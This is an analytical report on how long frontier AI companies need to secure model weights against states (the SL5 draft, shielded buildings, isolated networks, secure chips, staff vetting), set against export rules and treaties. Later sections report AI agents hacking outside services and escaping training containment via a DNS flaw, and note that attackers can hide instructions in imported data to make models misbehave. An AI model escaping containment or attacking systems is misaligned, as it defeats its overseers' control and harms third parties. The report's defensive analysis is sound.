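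The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. A company could move its weights and cut network connections in that time, but anything that takes longer, such as designing a chip, has to be done before the decision.

The draft is mainly for a company whose models can do nearly all of its AI research. Such a company would get most of a model's value from using it internally, so it could accept a network with no outside connection. In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive wrote that AI might be only one to two years from building its next generation by itself. If he was right, companies could need SL5 in 2027, before the task force's target date. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a web page from the Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the project, also expects SL5 to come too late for automated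 AI research unless companies change course.

### Shielded buildings

A company first has to decide what it is protecting. If it only needs to protect model weights and encryption keys, it can concentrate on the rooms that hold them. If it also wants to protect research methods, it needs offices that nobody can listen in on. The choice affects the site, the layout and the walls, so the company has to make it before the architect draws the plans.

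The draft borrows from ICD 705, the American intelligence agencies' rules for rooms that hold their most sensitive secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, normally without windows. Visitors pass through two sets of interlocking doors, and no wireless devices are allowed inside. Radio shielding and separate power equipment stop attackers from learning secrets by measuring the machines' emissions or electricity use. IAPS thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against such measurements.

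Server racks that handle the most sensitive models also need their own shielding, strong enough to cut the power of escaping signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion.

IAPS notes that building security features into a data centre from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding them later, and is sometimes the only option. A radio shield, for example, has to continue around every pipe, duct and cable, so adding one to a working data centre could mean removing the machines first.

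The United States learned at its embassy in Moscow how long security against a state can take. Construction began in 1979, but inspectors found listening devices that Soviet workers had hidden in the concrete, and work stopped in 1985. American crews later replaced the top floors, and diplomats did not move in until 2000.

More ordinary government projects have also taken years. The National Security Agency began building its Utah data centre in January 2011, and the work lasted until 2014, partly because of electrical failures. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency chose a site for its St. Louis campus in 2016, began building in 2019 and opened it in September 2025.

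Private companies can build much faster. In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set up a cluster of 100,000 chips in Memphis in 122 days. But xAI started with an old factory building and did not have to meet intelligence-agency building rules. Two to four years seems reasonable for a large secure site, though nobody has yet built one that meets the SL5 draft.

Nevo would add two steps before full construction: a feasibility study to check whether existing sites could be converted, then small pilot facilities to test the design by running finished models, without training new ones from scratch. A pilot facility could also house, in an emergency, a model found to be dangerous after training. According to MATS, an AI safety research programme, Thiergart's team is already prototyping mock SL5 data centres with frontier developers. These steps take time, but they cost less than discovering a design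 mistake in a finished building.

### Isolated networks

The draft puts all SL5 work on a network with no connection to the internet. Inside that network, "weight enclaves" hold the models and the machines that train or run them. Only code that the company has tested and digitally signed can run in an enclave, so experiments, including those designed by an AI model, run elsewhere on the isolated network.

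Before building enclaves to hold the model weights, the company has to work out which of its programs need direct access to the weights. It must then rewrite the others to work through a narrow connection. The network layout also depends on the buildings, because each enclave must fit inside a single facility.

Offices can join the isolated network from another city, so researchers could stay in San Francisco. Thiergart warned in 2025 that few would agree to move to a data centre in the desert. But each office must meet the same building rules, and two encryption devices from different makers must protect the link, in case one has a hidden flaw.

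The closest precedent is Microsoft's isolated AI service for American intelligence agencies. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that the company had spent 18 months getting GPT-4 to run on it. That service only ran a finished model, while training involves much more data and constant code changes, so moving a company's research onto an isolated network would probably take at least as long.

### Chips with security built in

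Even in a locked building, an intruder may take control of the host computer that an AI chip is plugged into. The draft therefore calls for confidential computing that the chip itself controls. The chip would limit which parts of its memory the host can read, encrypt everything it sends to other chips, and resist physical tampering.

Current chips do only some of this. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory protection depends partly on the host's main processor, and commercial designs still generally leave physical attacks out of scope. An attacker might also get data out by combining several permitted operations in an unusual order, which current chips cannot prevent.

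A vendor has to add these features before "tape-out", when it sends the finished design to the factory. Buyers therefore have to agree on what they need and persuade the vendor while the chip's basic design can still change. After production, they have to test a sample of the chips to check that the protections work.

Three to four years is a sensible planning range for getting a new security feature in AI chips from request to reliable use. Nvidia announced the H100 in March 2022 as its first AI chip with confidential computing, and Microsoft did not offer that feature to all its cloud customers until September 2024. Those two and a half years exclude the time Nvidia spent designing the chip. Manufacturing alone can take up to 26 weeks, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association. Google designed and deployed its first AI chip in 15 months, but the H100 is a better guide because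 Google's chip was fairly simple and built for its own use.

Companies may be able to avoid part of this wait. The draft suggests running only programs that have been shown in advance to be unable to leak data, alone or in combination. This would not need the vendor's help, but it would make engineering harder and would not make the chip resistant to tampering. It is also unclear whether it would work for all of a developer's research.

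Software that ties model weights to approved machines can be ready before the chips it relies on. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one such scheme from the company OPAQUE. Its public demonstration used synthetic evidence in place of proof from real chips.

### Vetted staff

The draft grades every job from 1 to 5 by how much damage the person in it could do. Everyone fills in a private version of the SF-86, the US government's long questionnaire for security clearances. People in the two highest grades also go through interviews, as do their references. The company repeats the screening every 18 months for the lowest grade and every 13 months for the highest.

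Only people in grade 5 may enter secure areas unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times. Keeping two people present for all 168 hours of a week takes at least nine employees working 40 hours each, without allowing for holidays and illness. A company with several sites would need dozens, plus more to escort technicians. It has to find and vet these employees before a site opens, because nobody else can let the technicians in.

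Government security clearances show how long vetting can take. In late 2024, an initial top-secret clearance took about eight months, even leaving out the slowest tenth of cases. A 2004 law had set a target averaging 60 days for the fastest 90% of clearances. In 2018, the government had a backlog of about 725,000 investigations. At a Senate Intelligence Committee (2024) hearing, chairman Mark Warner said that reform had already taken almost a decade. He described a system from the 1940s and 1950s that relied on paper and personal visits.

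A company can run its own checks faster, especially if it has only a few hundred people to vet. But it can't search government intelligence files, and it first has to write rules that comply with employment and privacy law. A year is a reasonable estimate for vetting the first group of staff. Since even eight months is longer than the six-month activation period, a company has to begin vetting before it decides to activate SL5.

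The completed questionnaires also become a new target for hackers. Ladish describes how Chinese state hackers stole about 22 million personnel records from the US government, including details that could help them blackmail people. A company that collects the same kind of information about its most trusted staff has to protect it almost as carefully as the weights.

### Checked supplies

An attacker who can't enter a building may be able to tamper with something before it arrives. Under the draft, companies would list their suppliers, rank them by how much harm each could do, and extend security requirements to the suppliers' subcontractors. Staff would test important parts and X-ray some of them before use. Companies would also buy from more than one source where they can.

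Ladish cites the F-35 fighter as a warning. Chinese hackers stole many of its designs by breaking into some of the less secure companies on the project and moving on from there. The US government had strong reasons to protect the aircraft, but it depended on too many suppliers to secure them all.

The company has to make these checks before it places its orders. Large electrical transformers took between 80 and 210 weeks to arrive in 2024, according to the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, so a company that rejected one at delivery could wait years for another. Replacing installed equipment is also slow. In December 2024, Congress was still adding money to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment, four years after it had required the replacement.

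Thiergart does not think American companies have time to move the whole supply chain to the United States, so they will have to inspect foreign parts. A few options, including a programme of trusted chip factories, are open only to government contractors.

### How the times add up

| Slow item | What has to come first | Closest evidence | Planning range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shielded building | A decision on what to protect, and a site with enough power | About three years in Utah, nearly six in St. Louis | 2 to 4 years |
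| Isolated network | The building layout, and a list of programs that need the weights | 18 months for Microsoft's isolated GPT-4 | 1.5 to 2 years |
| Chip security | Agreed requirements and a willing vendor | Two and a half years from announcing the H100 to general cloud use of its security features | 3 to 4 years |
| First group of vetted staff | Job grades and lawful screening rules | About eight months for a top-secret clearance | About 1 year |
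| Checked supplies | A ranked list of suppliers | 80 to 210 weeks for large transformers | 1.5 to 4 years |

The ranges are rough estimates, based on only one or two cases each. Faster engineering with AI might shorten some of them.

Much of this work can happen at the same time, so the total depends on the longest chain of tasks:

T = max(building, network, chips, staff, supplies) + installation and testing

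A company that started everything in December 2026, and needed six months at the end for installation and attack testing, would finish between mid-2030 and mid-2031 if it needed new chips. If it could use existing chips, and everything else went as fast as the table allows, it could finish in mid-2029. The task force's target of 2028 or 2029 is therefore realistic only for companies that started earlier or that find a good substitute for new chips.

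The calculation also shows that extra effort would help most on whichever task will finish last. Vetting staff twice as fast would not bring the date forward if the company were still waiting for chips. But if the company doesn't start vetting until the chips arrive, vetting could become the cause of the delay.

### A limit that is hard to add later

Like RAND's measures for SL4, the draft uses hardware to limit outgoing data, in this case from each weight enclave. If S is the size of the weights in bytes and b is the limit in bits per second, copying them takes

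t = 8S / b

seconds. The draft does not set a figure for b, so take 1 megabit per second as an illustration. Copying 2 terabytes would then take 16 million seconds, or about 185 days. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends a limit of this kind, slow enough for someone to discover and stop the copying.

A thief can shorten the wait by compressing the weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites early work suggesting that about one bit per weight may be enough, since the thief can retrain the model afterwards to repair some of the damage. If the 2 terabytes hold two trillion weights at one byte each, the compressed copy takes 23 days to transfer instead of 185. Restoring the original wait would require cutting the limit to 125 kilobits per second.

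The bandwidth limit also restricts legitimate work. At roughly four bytes per token, 1 megabit per second carries about 31,000 tokens of text per second. A company running 10,000 AI agents, each writing 50 tokens per second, would need about 16 times that. The draft suggests keeping the agents' reasoning inside the enclave and sending out only the results.

Compression can also help defenders. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that ordinary language usually compresses much better than model weights, so a company can set a tighter limit on outgoing data without losing as much useful text. It proposes that the strongest models answer only short questions from a weaker model outside, which then writes the full reply.

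Training across several sites is much harder to fit under the limit because the sites have to exchange gradients, the calculated adjustments to a model's weights. Gradients can take up about as much space as the weights. In ordinary training, chips exchange them at every step, often within seconds. At 1 megabit per second, a single exchange of 2 terabytes would take the same 185 days as the theft.

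Newer training methods need fewer exchanges, but even one exchange a day would require about 185 megabits per second. A thief who took control of that connection could steal the weights in a day. The draft therefore bans direct network connections between enclaves and requires any transfer above the limit to be carried on encrypted drives. It suggests couriers might carry one day's updates between sites for some kinds of reinforcement learning, but calls this speculative.

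Companies have been moving in the opposite direction. In November 2025 Microsoft described how it was linking data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta to train models together, which helps when no single place has enough electricity.

The choice between one campus and several is hard to reverse because a company makes it when it buys land and power. If it builds one large campus, it can leave the connection open for now and impose the limit when it needs SL5. If it spreads the same chips over five campuses, imposing the limit would stop the chips from training one model together. The company would then have to train smaller models at each site or spend years building a larger campus. But a single campus is easier to sabotage, and one power failure could stop all training.

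### What the draft leaves unsolved

Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5. A foreign intelligence service can prepare an agent with a clean history, and a company without access to government files may never find the agent's ties to that service. The government could help through classified contracts or a new law that lets it share information. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that the government should treat the companies' security as its own responsibility.

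Some problems would remain even with government help. Many of the companies' researchers are not American citizens, and the draft has no agreed way to screen them to the same standard. Laws in California and Illinois may also restrict how closely an employer can monitor its staff. The draft also leaves open whether a company's own security chief can credibly certify its buildings.

Long-distance connections may also be insecure. The draft calls for two encryption devices on each link, but its contributors are not sure that even several would stop a top state. If these links are unsafe, remote offices become difficult too, and more researchers would have to work where the computers are.

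The least solved problem is incoming data. An isolated network still needs new text, code and equipment settings from outside, and an attacker can hide instructions in them that make a model misbehave. The draft requires companies to hold all this data in a separate area until automated checks clear it, and to have people review what the checks flag. But no known check works reliably against a sophisticated attacker.

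Human review can't fill that gap at the scale of training. If a company imported 10 trillion tokens and the checks flagged only 0.1% of them, reviewers would have 10 billion to read. At 20,000 tokens an hour, that would take 500,000 hours, or about a year's work for 250 people. The draft allows companies to review a sample, but a sample could easily miss a few carefully hidden attacks.

Some of these problems need answers sooner than others. A better detector is mostly software, so a company can install it after the building is finished. New vetting powers may require a law and then months of investigations. The safety of long-distance links needs to be settled first, because it helps determine where companies should build, and they are already choosing sites.

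## Comparing the lead times of the measures

Securing a model against states takes years, but this is a reason to start that work first only if the other measures take less time. Most of them do, but chips with new security features could take about as long, and an international agreement with inspections could take longer.

The table gives a rough range for how long each measure takes to seriously hinder the actors it targets, starting from the day someone with the power to act decides to do so. This excludes the debate before that decision, except for the agreement, where most of the work is getting rival states to decide together.

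| Measure | Time from decision to effect | Who can decide | What is slow | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing access | Hours | The developer, or a government by order | Identity checks, if only some users should lose access | Anthropic's suspension of two models in June 2026 |
| Withholding weights | Immediate | The developer | Nothing, but the effect ends when someone else publishes an equivalent | Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 |
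| Customer vetting | Months | The developer | Checking each applicant | Project Glasswing grew from about 50 to 200 organisations in two months |
| Distillation defences | Weeks to months, for partial protection | The developer | Telling copiers from ordinary heavy users | Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges by copiers in February 2026 and about 190 million in September |
| Export rules on chips | Days to months to apply, 1 to 2 years to limit frontier training | A government, often with allies | Waiting for stockpiles to become outdated | DeepSeek released V3 14 months after sales of the chips it used had stopped |
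| Chip location checks | Months in software, 2 to 5 years in new hardware | A government, with the chip designer | Designing new chips and replacing old ones | Nvidia had optional software by December 2025 |
| Secrecy of methods | Weeks for basic compartments, years for the highest levels | The developer | Shielded offices and staff vetting | OpenAI's restrictions on discussing o1 |
| SL3 | 1 to 3 years | The developer | Removing stray copies and rebuilding internal tools | No company met it in 2024, and two were at or just below it in December 2026 |
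| SL5 | 3.5 to 4.5 years, or about 2.5 at best with existing chips | The developer, with chip vendors and probably the government | Chips, buildings and vetted staff | Similar government and commercial projects |
| International agreement with inspections | 5 to 7 years, perhaps 1 to 2 in a crisis | Several rival states | Negotiation, and monitoring devices that all sides trust | The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

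The claim clearly fails for SL3, which mostly requires changes to software and working habits. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* observed in September 2024 that no company met that level. OpenAI and Anthropic have needed more than two years to get close to it, but they were also racing to release products. A company that put security first could probably do it faster.

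### How long an international agreement takes

A committee of 18 nations negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty between 1965 and 1968. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968 but needed ratification by the United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and 40 other countries, so it did not enter into force until March 1970. The first inspection agreement under it, with Finland, took effect in February 1972, about seven years after the talks began.

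The IAEA had existed since 1957, and its first rules, which covered only research reactors and small power reactors, had given its inspectors some experience to build on. No such agency exists for AI. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation*, building one could take "years or decades", though governments could begin with shared safety tests and add inspections later.

Important countries can also join late. China and France did not join the nuclear treaty until 1992. North Korea joined in 1985, but inspections there did not begin until June 1992, and within a year it announced that it would withdraw. It left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Even so, while the treaty was being negotiated, some people predicted 25 to 30 nuclear-armed states within 20 years, and there are nine today. The treaty is probably part of the reason, so a slow measure can still be worth having.

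A crisis can shorten lead times. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point to the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 as a threat grave enough to bring rivals together quickly. A treaty banning most nuclear tests was in force a year later. But its negotiators had been discussing a ban since 1958, and they succeeded partly by leaving out underground tests, for which they could not agree on inspections.

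Inspections can also begin quickly once states have agreed to them. In December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty eliminating their medium-range missiles, and inspectors were at work by July 1988. The negotiations had taken six years, with a long break. An AI agreement could therefore be working within a year or two if governments were frightened enough, but nobody can plan when they will be.

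### What inspectors of AI could check

An AI agreement would also need ways to detect cheating. If N is the time to negotiate and ratify it, V the time to develop the technology for checking compliance, and I the time to install that technology and train inspectors, then

T = max(N, V) + I

A crisis shortens the time needed to negotiate an agreement (N) much more than the time needed to develop verification technology (V). If governments agreed within a year but the technology took four, they would have to rely on weaker checks in the meantime.

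Baker and colleagues reviewed the research and interviewed 18 experts to find out what those checks could be. They describe six largely independent ways to monitor projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. These need little preparation, but they could fail if only a few loyal people knew about a violation.

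The other three rely on equipment. Security features inside a chip could record the chip's activity. Devices on the cables between chips could compare the data passing through with what the owner has declared. Sensors could measure electricity use, for instance, to show whether a data centre is doing more work than declared. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around all three until researchers make substantial progress.

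Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras as soon as a country let them in, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. That would show where the chips were but not what they were computing. Adding a secure processor to existing chips, inside a case that resists tampering, would take one to three years. Building a data centre that rival states all trusted, where inspectors could rerun part of a declared training run, might take years of joint work because any supplier could have hidden a weakness in the equipment.

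Legal powers to inspect may also go unused. Scher notes that the treaty banning chemical weapons lets members demand short-notice inspections of any site in any member country, but none has ever done so. Domestic inspection has a better record. Regulators have kept full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978, and a government could do the same at its own AI companies without a treaty.

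An agreement that limits how countries use their models, as well as how they train them, would also depend on weight security. *Mechanisms* points out that monitors have to cover every copy of a model, which is possible only if the weights stay in a few known places. Inspectors would need proof that even a state's own insiders could not remove the weights. Even if diplomats finish quickly, such an agreement can't work fully until strong weight security is in place.

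This supports an early start on security, but also on other measures. *Mechanisms* lists six things that need work well in advance: weight security, secure processors, data centres that rivals trust, tracking of existing chips, tracking of the chip supply chain, and chips that can run models but not train them. The last would take at least two years to develop, and longer to produce in useful numbers. A government could begin all this work before any other country agreed to a treaty.

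### New chips and the slow effect of export rules

SL5 and location checks built into hardware both depend on new chips, but a company needs far fewer of them for SL5. It could install the first several thousand secure chips in one building and keep its most dangerous model there. A location requirement remains weak until most of the world's older chips are too slow to matter. *Mechanisms* estimates two to five years for new secure chips, including the time to replace much of the existing stock. This range overlaps with the estimate for SL5, so security does not clearly take longer than location checks.

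Export rules can take effect immediately, as the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models did, but a rule on chips works more slowly because the buyer keeps its existing stock. If the computing power used for frontier training keeps growing four- to fivefold a year, a stockpile that is just large enough today would meet only a tenth of the requirement after 17 to 20 months. Smuggling or renting chips abroad would lengthen this delay.

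A chip export rule has a shorter lead time than SL5, though not by much if a company can reach SL5 with existing chips. However, the rule starts to help as soon as it prevents a sale, so it can be useful even if a government adopts it late. An unfinished secure data centre protects nothing, and a company that finishes its security late may already have lost the weights.

### Whether a crash programme could beat the estimates

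Experts can be too pessimistic about what people can do in an emergency. Brundage hopes that security will turn out like COVID vaccines, which many people in 2020 expected to take years, but admits he has no very solid basis for that hope. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first thoroughly tested vaccine that December. The previous record for developing a new vaccine was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s.

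Governments achieved this partly by paying for factories before they knew which vaccines would work. An AI company could likewise order transformers early, build shielded rooms before settling every detail of the network, and pay two chip vendors to develop the same feature. Doing so would waste some money but might save a year or more.

Other reasons for the vaccines' success do not apply to security. Researchers had worked for years on the technology and on related viruses, while the SL5 draft still has no reliable way to check incoming data for hidden attacks. Vaccines were also easier to test. The Pfizer trial produced a clear result after 170 infections among about 43,000 volunteers, but a company testing its defences against spies cannot reliably count successful intrusions, because the best spies may remain undetected for years.

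The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, is a closer comparison. Its engineers built the first large plutonium reactor, at Hanford in Washington State, in about a year, which suggests that a government can construct complicated buildings much faster than it did in Utah or St. Louis. But vetting is one of the easiest things to rush when a project hires thousands of people quickly. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project who had passed British security checks, gave Soviet agents details of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was largely a copy.

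If an all-out effort halved every part of the SL5 schedule, the work would still take 21 to 27 months with new chips. That is close to the two to three years that Nevo proposed for a national sprint, so at least one expert estimate already assumes great urgency. It is also much longer than it would take to set up customer vetting or distillation defences. A crash programme could therefore shorten the wait considerably, but probably not enough to change how the measures rank by lead time.

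### How much of the work AI can speed up

AI has already made some software projects much faster. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to move Bun's 535,496 lines of code to another language, Rust, in 11 days. He thought the job would have taken a small team a full year. One copy of Claude wrote each piece, and at least two others checked it for mistakes. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, but the code is public and passed Bun's existing tests.

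Those tests contained about a million checks, so the agents could tell whether each change worked. No comparable tests exist for security, because a program can pass every test and still contain a flaw that only a foreign intelligence service knows about.

The larger limit is that much of SL5 is not software. If AI does a share s of a task k times faster, the whole task takes

new time = old time × (1 − s + s/k)

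Sumner's port was about 33 times faster than his estimate for a human team. Suppose AI achieved the same gain on half the work of building an isolated network, but didn't speed up the other half, which consisted of cabling, equipment and negotiations with suppliers. An 18-month job would then take a little over nine months. The company would still finish SL5 on the same date, because it would be waiting for the building or the chips.

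AI could help with those too, by checking chip designs, drafting planning applications or sorting through background questionnaires. But chips would still take time to manufacture, and investigators would still have to interview a candidate's former neighbours. The tools may also become unavailable. Gergely recounts in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that, a month after the port, the model Sumner had used was "out of action" because of the June export order.

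### OpenAI's isolation of its training

OpenAI made one of the largest recent security changes at a frontier company in the autumn of 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the work began after the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models also hacked four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped research tasks in which its frontier models could run code or reach the internet. It soon restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that many tasks were still waiting in August to move to upgraded systems.

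The quick repairs were not enough. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that agents had escaped again in September. *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (Radar Digital, 2026) reported that the models had exploited a flaw in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause.

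*OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) explains that OpenAI now trains its frontier models with a stored copy of the web. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, adds that the company can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

The pause lasted 11 days, but OpenAI began the work in July and needed a second attempt, so two to three months is a fairer estimate of the lead time. That is still fast for a company of its size, and the pause shows that managers can accept a major interruption when they think the danger is serious.

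But OpenAI was mainly trying to contain its models, rather than to stop people from stealing them. Blocking internet access also helps against theft, because it removes one way to send out stolen weights, but it does much less against a bribed engineer, a tampered server or a device that picks up radio signals from the machines. The block also applies to training, while the models that OpenAI sells have to run on systems that customers can reach. This helps explain why the company's reported rating in December was still no higher than SL3.

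In August, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern about a model's behaviour, which may be fast enough to catch an agent that is slowly escaping. But a thief with a ten-gigabit connection could copy a tenth of Kimi K3's weights in less than four minutes, so hardware limits on outgoing data are a better defence against theft than a faster alert.

The July attacks also show that AI is making attackers stronger. IFP estimates that AI hacking abilities double about every five months. At that rate, they would double about eight times during a 3.5-year SL5 project, though the trend may not last that long. Software defences designed at the start would need constant improvement, which AI could help with. Shielded walls and networks with no outside connection should hold up better because they do not depend on finding every software flaw before attackers do. As AI improves, companies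 may finish the software work sooner but have more need of the physical protections, which take longer to build.

### The claim that survives

Security does not always have the longest lead time. A company that treats security as urgent can reach SL3 faster than a government can make an export rule fully effective or get new chips into wide use. A negotiated agreement with reliable inspections would probably take longer to reach than SL5, and its timing depends on rivals whom no single government controls.

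The evidence indicates that protecting against the most capable states' top-priority operations takes at least about as long as any other measure a single company or government could adopt on its own. Chips, secure buildings and vetted staff account for most of that time, and neither AI nor a crash programme seems likely to reduce it to a few months. Work on those parts needs to start early, while much of the software can wait. The case for starting early is equally good for devices that check compliance with an international agreement, since they may also need new chips and engineers can begin designing them before anyone signs a treaty.

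## Deciding when to start and who pays

Because the slow parts of SL5 take years, someone has to pay for them before anyone can be sure they will be necessary. The date to begin comes from counting backwards. If D is the date when a company needs the protection and L is the lead time, then

latest start = D − L

Nobody knows D, so a planner has to choose an acceptable risk, find the latest date at which the chance that a dangerous model exists is still that low, and count back from that date.

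### What another year of waiting costs

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A company starts work on SL5 in December 2026 and needs three years, so it finishes at the end of 2029. Three years is between the earlier estimates for projects with existing chips and with new ones. If there is a 70% chance that a model needing SL5 exists by then, there is the same chance of a gap, a period when the company has the model but not the protection.

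Suppose the first such model has a 20% chance of appearing in mid-2027, 25% in mid-2028, 25% in mid-2029 and 15% in mid-2030. Suppose also, as in earlier examples, that spies have a 30% chance each year of stealing the weights until SL5 is ready.

| Start | SL5 ready | Chance of a gap | Average gap, counting no gap as zero | Chance of theft during a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | End of 2028 | 45% | 5 months | 12% |
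| December 2026 | End of 2029 | 70% | 12 months | 26% |
| December 2027 | End of 2030 | 85% | 21 months | 42% |

Waiting until December 2027 adds only 15 percentage points to the chance of a gap, but it adds nine months to the gap's average length, because every gap that would have happened anyway lasts a year longer. A planner who looks only at the chance of a gap will underestimate the harm from waiting.

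To keep that chance to 20%, the company would have had to start in December 2024. Starting late is still worthwhile, since every month saved shortens the gap. The company could also avoid a gap by waiting to train the model until the protection was ready, but the example assumes that it doesn't wait.

The real date could come sooner. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated in October, Anthropic (2026) called it plausible that its systems could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. The SL5 draft is mainly for companies with such systems, and a three-year project would have had to start in early 2024 to be ready by then. Anthropic's claim is weaker than saying this is likely, but even a modest chance can justify starting the project.

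### Starting too early and starting too late

Nevo puts the cost of full-scale SL5 facilities at tens of billions of dollars. If they cost $20 billion and tying up that money a year too soon costs 8%, starting a year too soon would cost $1.6 billion. In the example, starting in December 2026 instead of a year later cuts the chance of theft by about 16 percentage points. The earlier start is therefore worth its cost if a theft would do more than about $10 billion of damage, counting harm to everyone. Anthropic spent roughly that much on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

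This comparison leaves out some costs of starting early. The company may build to a design that soon becomes outdated, which is a serious risk while the SL5 Standard is still a preliminary draft. If no model ever needs SL5, the company loses everything it spent on the extra security, though it can still use the building and chips for ordinary work.

Given this uncertainty, Nevo wants the capacity built in advance, as an option, and argues that having it does not in itself slow AI progress. The company or government pays early for work that takes a long time but hardly disturbs researchers, and postpones anything that would slow them down.

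The table shows when work would have to start to reach SL5 by the end of 2030, based on the earlier planning ranges and allowing six months for installation and testing. The first date in each range applies if the work takes as long as the slowest estimate.

| Work | Latest start | Effect on research before SL5 is switched on |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in new chips | Mid-2026 to mid-2027 | Almost none |
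| Shielded building | Mid-2026 to mid-2028 | Little, though it competes for money and electricity |
| Checked supplies | Mid-2026 to end of 2028 | Little |
| Isolated network | Mid-2028 to end of 2028 | Some work for engineers, but large once researchers have to use it |
| First group of vetted staff | Mid-2029 | Little |

If the slowest estimates are right, the deadline for starting the first three had already passed by December 2026. Site design and agreements with chip vendors should therefore come first. Vetting can start later, but it is cheap enough to begin early in case it takes longer than expected.

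Cutting off the internet, limiting outgoing data and moving researchers onto isolated machines can wait, because these measures are a daily burden. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitored. That system watches for misbehaving models rather than spies, but the estimate suggests how much computing power constant checks can require.

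An option also has to be usable in time. If activation takes six months, the company needs at least that much warning or has to hold the model back. Until then, the company has to maintain the option, because vetted staff leave and chips age. Managers can keep putting off activation, so the company should decide beforehand who gives the order and on what evidence.

### Promises that depend on a warning

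Many AI companies have promised stronger security once a model passes a capability threshold. This spares them from paying for protection that they may not need. It works if the warning, W, is at least as long as the lead time. Otherwise the gap lasts

L − W

unless the company stops work on the model.

OpenAI had very little warning with Astra, a model it was developing in the summer of 2026. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reported that after a few days of tests the company could not rule out that Astra had "Critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its safety policy. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI then began adding stricter controls, including better protection and encryption for the weights.

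The promise did slow Astra's development, as OpenAI's policy required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). But on 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical and judged it safe enough to release. The safeguards it described were against misuse by customers and unauthorised actions by the model, not theft.

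Twenty-five days is enough time to improve software and suspend risky experiments, but not to build a shielded data centre. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests a model's ability to turn software flaws into attacks, compared with 32% for Kimi K3. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen some of the test material before, but the model also built working attacks from previously unknown flaws.

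The warning may also be unclear. When Anthropic (2026) rewrote its safety policy in February, it admitted that its thresholds had been much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Stronger models were available before longer laboratory studies could be finished.

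### What three companies promise now

Anthropic has weakened its promise the most. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's old policy committed it to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place before reaching the next capability level. The February rewrite removed the pause, which was the only part of the policy that could have prevented a gap in protection if the security work took longer than the warning time allowed.

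Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could replace all the company's researchers. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following it alone. The company still promises to delay such a model if it clearly has a significant lead, or if every competitor at that level has strong protections that Anthropic has yet to match. Neither condition covers a close race against a careless competitor, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

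Anthropic had made an earlier change on 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated a stricter set of protections called ASL-3. It decided that those protections did not have to stop sophisticated insiders or any employee working under a state's control. Previously it had excluded only the most sophisticated state-controlled insiders, according to a version history from Anthropic (2026). The company argued that people were more likely to misuse the model by getting around its safeguards than by stealing it. That argument is reasonable for amateur bioterrorists, but it does not address theft by a foreign intelligence service.

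Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic now had almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models. Anthropic's defence is that it could have kept its old structure by defining the higher levels loosely enough to meet easily. A company's admission that it can't reach SL5 alone is more useful to planners than a promise it would break, but it is also a reason for governments to act.

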